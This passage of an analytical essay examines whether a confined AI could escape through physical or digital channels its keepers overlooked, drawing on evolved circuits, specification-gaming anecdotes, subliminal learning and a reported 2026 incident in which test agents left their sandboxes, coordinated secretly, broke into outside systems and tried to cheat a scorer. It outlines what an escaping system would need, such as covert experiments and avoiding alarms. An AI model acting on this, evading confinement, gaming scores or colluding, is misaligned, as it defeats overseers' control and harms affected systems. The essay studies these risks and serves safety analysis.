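The Sussex circuits support the first premise of the argument, that a real device has more causal paths than its designers' model contains. They also support part of the second, because a search found some of those paths without anyone specifying them. Bird and Layzell go further, writing that this kind of evolution will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit's behavior. But a confined AI is a program on an ordinary computer, and the experimenters gave their circuits several advantages that such a program may lack.

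### A score for every trial

Thompson measured the chip's actual output in each of his 250,000 trials, so evolution could exploit stray charge without any description of it. A confined program may get no such feedback about the analog behavior of its hardware.

An invented example shows how much the score helps. Suppose a signal gets out of a box only if 20 independent two-way settings are all correct, which makes about a million possible combinations. If each correct setting raises a score, the system can flip the settings one at a time, keep the improvements and finish within 21 trials. If it gets feedback only on whether the whole combination works, it needs about half a million trials on average. If it gets no feedback, it can't tell when to stop, but it can still try all million combinations, one of which will let the signal out.

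The last case gives the proponent a good reply. At a thousand attempts a second, a system can try a million combinations in about 17 minutes, so it doesn't need feedback when there are few enough possibilities. But each extra binary setting doubles the time, and 60 settings would take more than 36 million years. Thompson's strings had 1,800 settings, although many different strings would presumably have worked.

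Trials on hardware have also become cheap. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*, evolved networks of 100 logic cells on a hobbyist FPGA board to recognize handwritten digits. They scored 100 networks on 2,000 digits each in every one of 10,000 generations, and the run took several hours. At 0.32 microseconds per digit, those million scorings needed only about 11 minutes of the chip's time. With a trained classifier reading the outputs, accuracy rose from about 31% to almost 60%. (The researchers had squeezed each image into 32 bits, so even a good conventional network could not have passed about 87%.)

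A fast machine can therefore run plenty of trials, as long as it can read some number that depends on the physical state of the hardware. Ordinary programs can usually read a clock and work out how long an operation took, and on many computers they can read a temperature or count memory errors. Keepers can remove these readings if they think of them, but a sensor they forget is an unlisted channel into the box, and the system could use it to run experiments that nobody knows about. Even so, the system could learn only about its own machine this way, not whether a device across the room had responded.

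Training has the same limitation. It adjusts a machine-learning system according to scores that a computer calculates from digital outputs. If two versions produce identical outputs but one radiates more, they get the same score, so training has no tendency to favor the one that radiates more. Training will not produce anything like the evolved radio unless stray physical effects can change the score.

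### Is a program like the chip or like a simulation?

Thompson's cells worked without a clock or the other rules that enforce the digital abstraction, but the processor that runs a confined program is still built to those rules. The program determines which instructions run and on what data, but it cannot rewire the transistors or switch off the clock.

The missing clock may have mattered more than the free wiring. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues fixed the connections between cells at random and let evolution change only each cell's function, meaning the output it gives for each combination of inputs. Their networks, which had no clock, still used physical delays. One task was to repeat a stream of bits three steps late, and within 250 generations evolution produced a network that did this with 100% accuracy. The network had no memory chips, and the researchers attribute its memory to the capacitance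 of the hardware and the time signals took to travel through it.

Bird and Layzell explain the evolved radio through the more general idea of a novel sensor, which responds to something that an organism or device has not used before. Their biological example is the mammalian ear, which contains a bone that once supported the gills of fish, later propped up the jaw, and began to transmit vibrations in early land animals.

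Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot reproduce this process, because its author fixes the possible interactions in advance and leaves out most of the world to keep the computation manageable. Even if a sensor is new from the simulated creature's point of view, they say, choosing it from a finite list is different from constructing it. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who observed that there are infinitely many ways to divide the world into ecological niches, and that only the presence of an organism reveals which of them are niches. Likewise, they say, a disturbance in the environment counts as a stimulus only when some device responds to it, so nobody can list all the possible stimuli in advance.

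This argument works well against a simulation whose author writes in the sensors one by one, but less well against one that computes low-level physics and lets sensors arise from it. In the second case, the author chooses the laws without knowing all their consequences. A complete simulation of electromagnetism would contain radio even if its author had never heard of radio. Bird and Layzell mainly claim that such a complete simulation is impossible in practice, and the practical evidence, including the failed simulation of their own oscillators, supports them. Winfield (2024) makes a similar point about robots that swim in real water in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. The interaction between tail and water is very hard to simulate, but a physical experiment automatically includes all of it, along with the small differences between one robot's motors and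 another's.

We can place a program on one side of this line or the other by checking it for the three features that Pask's dish and the evolved radio shared: a physical existence, parts with no fixed function, and sensitivity to many influences. A computer running a program has the first, but engineers design it to lack the other two. Its digital circuits are designed so that heat, mains hum and radio noise do not turn a 0 into a 1. Two processors of the same model give the same answers even though their transistors differ.

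The program is therefore like the simulation in what it can read. Apart from leaks such as clock readings, it has access only to values that some designer defined. But it is like the chip in its physical effects, because the digital abstraction keeps the surroundings from changing the bits much better than it keeps computation from affecting the surroundings. Every instruction draws an amount of current that depends on the instruction and the data, so running any program warms the case and emits a little radiation. The program can disturb the air around it without being able to observe that it has done so.

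### Sending to a receiver that nobody prepared

In the radio experiment, the nearby PCs transmitted the signal and evolution shaped only the receiver. No circuit in these experiments sent a signal that a device elsewhere in the laboratory acted on. A confined AI would have to transmit, as the PCs did, but into a room where nothing had evolved to pick up its signal.

Proponents can point out that the PCs leaked a detectable signal though nobody was trying to send one, and that modern buildings are full of radio receivers, so the system would not need to create one. But a phone or wireless router responds only to signals in particular frequency bands, above a certain strength and in a set format. The formats are public, and a system that has read the standards would know them. The evolved circuits do not show whether a processor could physically produce such a signal at sufficient strength.

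The oscilloscope that completed Layzell's NOT gate is the closest the Sussex experiments come to an outside receiver. Keepers who monitor a box also connect instruments to it. They list these instruments as ways to see in, but may not have considered what else could pass along the same wires. But the current through Layzell's oscilloscope affected nothing beyond the circuit itself.

### Circuits that worked in only one place

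Many of the evolved circuits failed when conditions changed. Tech Briefs describes a gate evolved at 27°C whose spurious response grew as the temperature rose to 180°C, and its developers had to evolve another for the higher temperature. Bird and Layzell compare this to organisms in steady environments, which can safely specialize. On this view, a trick that depends on one temperature and one chip is of little use to a system that must succeed in conditions it has never encountered.

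A proponent can reply that an escape has to work only once, on one machine, in a room probably kept at a steady temperature, so fragility is a less serious defect than it would be in a product that has to work for every customer. This is a fair answer to the objection about changing conditions.

However, fragility causes a second difficulty because it limits how much anyone can work out from general knowledge. Layzell's oscillators changed frequency with each new set of transistors, and two processors with the same data sheet can also differ physically. A system could know everything in that data sheet and still have to measure how its own processor behaves. Engineers face the same problem. NASA's *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes electronics for space missions that cope with harsh conditions by having a separate processor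 keep checking the circuit.

### Can understanding replace trials?

Evolution found these effects without understanding any electronics. Supporters of the argument think this strengthens their case, since a system that does understand electronics should find more such effects, and sooner. That follows if the system has the same access to the hardware. But evolution works by running experiments, and an intelligent system that runs none could be worse at finding these effects than a simple procedure that runs many.

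Thompson and Layzell had a working tone discriminator on the bench and knew electronics thoroughly, but they never identified what kept time in it. A supporter of the argument can take this as evidence that people are bad at recognizing such effects, while a skeptic can take it as evidence that knowledge achieves little without the right measurement. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiment. The best-known argument that it can go very far is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008).

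The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as a sequence of bits, which stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. A new block arrives ten years later. By comparing neighboring groups of bits, scientists work out that each block is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture shows the objects moving, and physicists revise their equations after the third. Eventually humanity concludes that the senders are not very bright, persuades them to grant internet access, and takes control of their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the senders.

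Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can deduce. One additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. To show where the limit lies, he uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as each bit arrives. Nobody can run this method, because it needs infinite computing power, but it shows that data can support far more conclusions than people draw from them. He objects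 that people hear that a limit exists and assume it is low.

He is right about this, and the point applies to a confined AI too. Picking out one arrangement of a room from a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits of relevant information, which is less than this sentence takes up in a computer's memory. A system that has read a few pages written by its keepers could easily have received that much, and the keepers might have no idea which words gave it away. But those pages might contain no information about whether a particular radio in the next room is switched on, and in that case no amount of intelligence could work it out from them.

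The characters in the story also never use an unlisted physical channel. They become fairly sure that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer, but they decide not to probe it for bugs in case they shut themselves down. They get out through conversation. Once they have internet access, they read the senders' physics papers and learn a great deal from experiments the senders have already done. The story therefore gives more reason to worry about letting a system talk and read than about its hardware.

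A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the apple claim in 2023. He takes it to mean that a superintelligence with only three frames would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of theories, and that with one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass it would consider general relativity fairly likely. He grants that the first few frames would teach it a lot. It could infer that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

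Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, and titotal's main point is that the video contains no sign of this. Two apples would fall side by side without visibly moving toward each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a meter apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (The post gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Detecting the attraction between ordinary objects took an experiment like Henry Cavendish's in the 18th century, with a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

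The webcam footage would also fit many rival theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simple theories counts against it. General relativity needs still more evidence, because the observations that favored it over Newton's theory included a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun. At the end, titotal reveals that the two pictures shown to readers were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

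He acknowledges that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the system would think of the equations. That claim is much easier to defend, because the mathematics of curved space existed before Einstein used it for gravity. But thinking of a theory is not enough for an escape, because a system that thought of a thousand ways its processor might affect the room would still need some way to tell which were real.

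Titotal also expects a real system to have far more information than his imaginary one, which weakens his reply somewhat. A modern AI has read physics textbooks, so it would not need to discover gravity or radio. But a confined AI would still have to isolate small effects, including stray effects in its particular chip that the textbooks don't describe. Larger effects that it hasn't measured hide these, just as the breeze hides the attraction between the apples.

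### Pinball and long plans

Heninger and Johnson (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, identify chaos as another limit, which would remain even if a system had excellent data. In chaotic systems, of which weather is the standard example, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for several days, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

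*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a ball bouncing between three round disks of radius R that are at least a distance L apart. Two possible parallel paths of the ball, a tiny distance d apart, hit a disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. For a ball aimed at the center, those directions differ by an angle of d/R. Since a ball bounces off at the same angle it arrives, the two paths leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5.

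An initial uncertainty of 10^−10 meters, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Even a ten-thousandfold improvement in precision would extend the prediction by fewer than six bounces.

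AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a familiar kind of story about confinement. A boxed AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts considers such stories ridiculous because a chaotic system somewhere along the chain will make the outcome unpredictable for any intelligence. It adds that few people's views about AI risk depend on them.

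Critics reply that chaos limits what an agent can predict more than what it can achieve. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter argues that we therefore can't infer from the 12-bounce limit how well anyone can play. Fast control can make up for poor prediction, as when high-speed systems hold a chaotic plasma in place in fusion reactors. The commenter adds that somebody who needed a high score would steer the ball with magnets or open the back of the machine with a credit card, which is the unforeseen-channels argument applied to pinball. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also prove that humans can't make plans. It argues that chaos would protect us only if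 humanity had already found nearly all of the world's predictable structure, which we have no good reason to believe.

These replies are convincing about intelligence in general but less so about a boxed AI, because control requires a steady supply of information and a steady means of acting on the system, and a box is meant to deny the AI both. AI Impacts notes that nobody can control a chaotic system without some way to put a signal into it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter notes that a chaotic system will stop doing what you want once you lose your connection to it. Cloud seeding can influence the weather, for example, but controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day.

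Chaos is a strong objection to a plan of one nudge followed by a long wait. It matters much less for escape through an unlisted physical channel, because the path can be very short. Radio waves cross a room in billionths of a second, with no chain of unpredictable events on the way. Chaos would also do little to stop a system that had reached the internet, because the system would have feedback again and could correct its plans as it went.

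### What a confined system would need

To use an unlisted channel, a confined system would have to know enough physics to see that its operations affect some carrier, and enough about its surroundings to expect a receiver. It would have to measure how its particular machine behaves, unless the effect is the same on every machine of that type. It would then have to try the channel, possibly many times, without setting off an alarm. The experimental setup provided all of this for the evolved circuits.

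| Requirement | Evolved circuits | Confined program |
|---|---|---|
| A physical effect to vary | Evolution reconfigured the cells or switches | Instructions that change current, heat or timing |
| Facts about this particular machine | Every trial ran on that machine | Clock readings, error counts or sensors, if the keepers left any |
| A receiver | The instruments that measured the score | Outside equipment that it has read about or has to guess at |
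| A sign of success | A score after every trial | A path back into the box, or nothing |
| Repeated attempts | 250,000 for the tone discriminator | As many as it can make before anyone notices |

A system could skip some of these steps by choosing a strong effect that works on every machine of its type, a common type of receiver, and a small enough number of combinations to try blindly. But such effects are also the easiest for keepers to list, because engineers have usually already documented them. The effects that nobody would list, such as the one Thompson's chip used for timing, tend to be ones that a system could find only by experimenting on its own hardware. So if the keepers cannot recognize a channel, the system is less likely to be able to use it.

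The two premises fit together best if some effect works on every machine, follows from physics that the system has already read about, and has never occurred to anyone. Yudkowsky's air conditioner would be such an effect for someone in the 11th century, except that the physics behind it had not yet been written down. Today's engineers have the same textbooks as the system, so the system would have to find a consequence of known physics that generations of specialists had missed.

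## Have learning systems and AI agents used routes their designers left out?

Most learning systems run as software on ordinary computers, where the digital abstraction keeps them from using a chip's stray voltages as Thompson's circuits did. But a program also has digital surroundings, such as other programs, files, memory limits, rounding rules and services shared between machines. Designers leave parts of these out of their models too, and optimizers have been finding the omissions since at least the 1990s.

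Some of the routes they found were of a kind the designers could have listed, such as a network connection left open. Others may have fallen outside the designers' understanding of the machine, as refrigeration did for Yudkowsky's 11th-century person. The premise about recognition depends on finding cases of this second kind. A workable way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether specialists had described that kind of route before the optimizer used it.

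### Crashed opponents and a forced gripper

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run artificial evolution on computers. In one, students in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in which their programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student entered a neural network that could choose squares very far away. The network evolved to move immediately to a very distant square, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

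Like the tic-tac-toe program in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the Austin network won by means other than good play, but it did not need to understand memory or its opponents. A forfeit counted as a win, so evolution kept whatever caused forfeits.

In the same year, a researcher named Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that catches the plane. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number representing it was too big for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the plane or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

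Another group used evolution to repair faulty programs, and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare against, and gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. The designers thought of a candidate as something that reads an input and writes an output, but it could also change the files used to score it.

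The closest case to physical confinement involves a robot arm. Ecarlat and colleagues had an algorithm search for arm movements that would put a small box in as many different places on a table as possible. Then they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and left the box wedged between them. Keepers who limit a system's actuators, as Bostrom's physical containment requires, assume that a disabled part stays disabled, but here the arm's working joints could still force the gripper open.

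Specialists would have recognized the kind of route used in each of these cases. Programmers knew about memory exhaustion, numerical overflow and careless file permissions long before 1997, and anyone who had pried the fingers open by hand would have known they could move.

### Arithmetic that its designers treated as exact

In 2017, OpenAI researchers deliberately used a gap in computer arithmetic. A neural network passes numbers through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results. Between layers, a network normally applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without these steps, a stack of layers is mathematically equivalent to one layer, because multiplying by three tables of weights in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product. A deep network without nonlinear steps should therefore be no better than a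 shallow one.

That proof assumes exact arithmetic. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) explains that a common format for storing numbers has a smallest normal value of 2^−126, or about 10^−38, and that some software rounds anything smaller to zero. Let m be that smallest value, a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. Adding first gives 0.9m, which the computer rounds to zero, so (a + b) × c = 0. Multiplying first gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The ordinary rules of algebra therefore fail near zero, which makes the supposedly linear network nonlinear.

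The researchers tested whether a network could use this rounding to recognize handwritten digits. With backpropagation, the standard training method, the network got 92% of unseen digits right. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight from the layers' formulas, which don't include rounding. The researchers then trained the same network with evolution strategies, which makes small random changes to the weights, runs each altered network and shifts the weights toward the changes that scored well. Accuracy rose to 96.7%.

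The researchers knew about the rounding beforehand and scaled the network's numbers into the range where it matters, so the case doesn't count as a discovery by the optimizer. It does isolate a difference that also mattered at Sussex. Evolution strategies could respond to the rounding because they ran the machine, while backpropagation used a description of the machine that left the rounding out.

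### A map that contained the photograph

CycleGAN is a method for translating one kind of image into another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps back into photographs. The training score rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals.

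These goals conflict because a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so photographs with different trees and roof colors can correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructed photographs matched the originals almost perfectly. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although that part of the map looked solid gray.

When the researchers boosted the contrast of the gray areas, they found fine variation that the real maps lacked. They then added noise to the maps to see what the second network relied on. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which a person would not notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could. Smoother noise, which varied over a few pixels, did little damage. The photograph's details were therefore stored in a faint signal that changed from one pixel to the next.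 Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

The researchers could also start from almost any map and compute a tiny change that made the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The changed map looked the same as the original.

Training produced the sender and the receiver together, and no designer had planned the channel between them. The second network became steadily more sensitive to the faint signal during training, which made the first network's task easier. A confined program would not normally have a receiver that improves alongside it, unless its keeper trains several systems on a shared score and assumes that they exchange only what a person can see.

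People had long hidden messages in the fine detail of pictures, so a specialist could have listed this route. Keepers could also close it without decoding anything. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), a later paper on images of cell nuclei, did this by converting each generated image into a sum of coarse and fine patterns and setting the finest ones to zero. The filter also removes real fine detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, but its designers judged that the task did not need it.

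### Riding a box

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite score. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%.

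After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers believed this would be the last stage.

By 380 million games, or about 91 billion steps of play, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let an agent move itself whether or not its feet were on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building a shelter.

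OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of its agents' strategies, and that agents quite often exploit a physics engine in ways its builders did not intend. In other examples from OpenAI, reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by abusing the simulated contact between objects, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

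Box surfing relied on a movement rule the researchers had written themselves, not on hidden physics. They had missed one of the rule's consequences. Researchers already knew that agents exploit simulators. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that knocked corners of their own bodies together, triggering a bug that threw them into the air.

### Preferences that travel through numbers

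A more recent finding involves a route that would have been much harder for designers to list. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, which means continuing its training on a small new set of examples. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats.

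*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers before any fine-tuning. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did so in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself raise the rate. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored cats did so in 91.1%.

The filter missed the trait because it searched for words, and the trait was in the statistics of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how simple those statistics could be. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers from a biased teacher. Then they took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those counts, so no number depended on the question or on its neighbors. In small models from the Pythia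 family, students trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's lists. In four models from the OLMo family, the figure was 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers had shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers in larger models and found that most of the transfer disappeared. Some models therefore pick up the trait from little more than how often each number appears, while others also need the order of the numbers.

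Someone who compared the frequency tables of a biased and an unbiased teacher might notice the difference, but a person or program checking the lists for references to cats would not, because no single list contains any.

Filters also miss traits in ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. The experimenters removed every answer that mentioned the subject and had another language model, which knew the subject, flag even subtle hints. The preference still passed to the student model. Later investigators found that the remaining text contained traces that models and human readers could often identify, so part of the leak was ordinary meaning that the filter had missed.

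Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with a line of standing instructions naming the student as ChatGPT. One of these students, tested with the same line, named the wolf 97.9% of the time, against 8.9% for the untrained model. The figure was 13% without the line and 0.9% with a line naming the student as Qwen. The researchers found no transfer for dolphins and none at all in the Llama 3.1 model.

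They also noticed that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA.

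Feng and colleagues dispute this. They tuned the training step size separately for each rank and found that transfer falls steadily as the rank rises. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Each figure comes from the step size that gave the most transfer, so both are close to the best case for the effect. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but it took vastly more data. Tang and colleagues also got transfer in a small Pythia model without LoRA.

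Feng and colleagues found that low-rank updates, penalties on large weight changes and larger sets of examples all strengthened the transfer. Engineers often restrict how far fine-tuning can move a model, and one would expect this to block strange side effects. In this case, a keeper relying on the usual precautions would have made the leak worse.

Transfer also depends on the base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models trained from different random starting weights, and offered a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point would help. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in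 their starting weights and in the order of their training data, the share fell to 19% and the typical gain to 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.

The experimenters knew about the channel, since they deliberately passed the numbers from one model to the other. They had not accounted for how much information the numbers could carry, which was also Armstrong's worry about the questions put to an oracle. However, the route works only if somebody trains a closely related model on thousands of the confined system's outputs, and the keepers would normally do that training.

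Nobody scored the teacher on whether the student came to like cats, so the transfer was a side effect rather than the result of a search. The transfer is good evidence that real systems have more causal paths than their designers' models include, but it is not evidence that a smarter optimizer finds more of them.

### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work alone had also been leaving one another messages in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software.

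OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

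The agents were trying to score well on the test. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. This fits the claim that the argument does not need a system that wants to escape. It also shows that agents may use a route because they expect it to raise their score, even if it does not.

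The routes were all of familiar kinds. OpenAI had connected the software service to the internet so that it could fetch packages, and the agents used it to fetch other things. They also used credentials that people had left exposed online. On another cloud platform, Modal, they ran their own code through a customer's unprotected entry point. Modal's chief technology officer said it had been open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some of the software flaws were previously unknown, but security engineers routinely deal with flaws in connected software.

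An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what the team had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the board, but by July 8 agents had found another way to post messages. An alert on July 19 led to the investigation that connected the agents to the break-in.

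The agents had nearly everything a program in a sealed room would lack. Systems on the network responded to their attempts, the agents could try repeatedly, and the receivers were other computers built to answer requests. The software service was there because agents need software to do their work. This is much stronger support for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that making a box useful opens it than for the idea of a hidden physical channel.

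### Sorting the cases

| Case | Route | Had specialists already described this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 1997 | Opponents ran out of memory | Yes |
| Aircraft brakes, 1997 | A number too large to store | Yes |
| Program repair | Scoring files that a candidate could delete | Yes |
| Disabled gripper | Fingers that open under force | Yes |
| Linear networks, 2017 | Rounding near zero | Yes, and the researchers set out to use it |
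| CycleGAN, 2017 | Faint detail in an image | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | A movement rule that worked off the ground | Yes, as a flaw in a simulator |
| Subliminal learning, 2025 | The statistics of unrelated numbers | Not in this form |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | A shared service, exposed credentials and software flaws | Yes |

Leaving out the linear networks, where nobody was surprised, seven of the eight cases used a kind of route that specialists could have named beforehand. The exception was subliminal learning. Specialists could also have named the evolved radio's kind of route, because engineers knew that computers emit radio waves. The unidentified effect that kept time in Thompson's chip belongs with subliminal learning.

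Identifying a kind of route does not close every route of that kind. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved player of the video game Q\*bert that raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by exploiting an unknown bug. The original developers, who had made a different version of the game, did not know of the bug either, even after decades of play. Knowing that games have bugs had not helped anyone find this one. A defence that works against the whole kind at once does help, as discarding fine detail does for images. Disconnecting a machine does the same for every flaw that an agent could reach only over a network, although the machine is then less useful.

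These cases therefore support the premise that optimizers use routes outside their designers' model, and the weak claim that people should not rely on confinement alone. They give much less support to the premise that keepers cannot recognize the route in advance. They provide almost no evidence about physical channels out of a computer, because every case that ran purely in software used only the computer's digital behavior. Human attackers have used physical flaws in memory chips and processors, but none of these optimizers did.

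Selective reporting can bias the figures in either direction. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers specifically for surprises, then chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits". Nobody counted the runs in which evolution did what its designers expected. The collection shows that surprises happen in many laboratories, but not how often an optimizer acts outside its designers' model. Readers who see one striking case after another will probably overestimate that frequency.

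However, people can report only the routes they notice and understand. A crash, a suspiciously perfect score or a security alert prompts someone to investigate, and a familiar kind of flaw is easier to diagnose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers notice and explain 70% of familiar kinds of routes but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. If they recorded seven familiar cases and one unfamiliar one, we would expect the true totals to be about ten and five. Unfamiliar routes would then be a third of all routes but only an eighth of those recorded.

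Hindsight biases judgment in the same direction. Lehman and colleagues warn that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and ask readers to make allowance for experimenters who failed to foresee it. Checking whether specialists had already described a kind of route reduces this bias but does not remove it, because whoever sorts the routes also decides how broad a "kind" is. Almost any break-in would count as listable under "a flaw in connected software", but the OpenAI incident would look far less predictable under a narrower heading, such as agents with separate tasks using an installation service to organize a joint attack.

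## How much does known physics rule out?

How broadly to define a kind of route is a matter of judgment for software flaws, but physical channels can be sorted by the particles and forces that make up everything in a room. Physicists did not draw up that list after the fact to fit channels already discovered. If it is complete, the keepers of a box don't have to imagine every trick a smarter system might try. They can work out how much of each carrier gets past the wall, and information theory limits how much information a carrier can deliver at a given strength. Defenders of confinement can therefore argue that these limits apply to channels nobody has thought of as well as to known ones, however clever the sender is.

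### Everything that could carry a signal

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the best case for a complete list in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He argues that we have good reason to believe that physicists completely know the laws governing matter at everyday energies. These laws, called the Core Theory, combine the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity. The Core Theory applies where gravity is weak, which is everywhere except near black holes, in the very early universe and perhaps around neutron stars.

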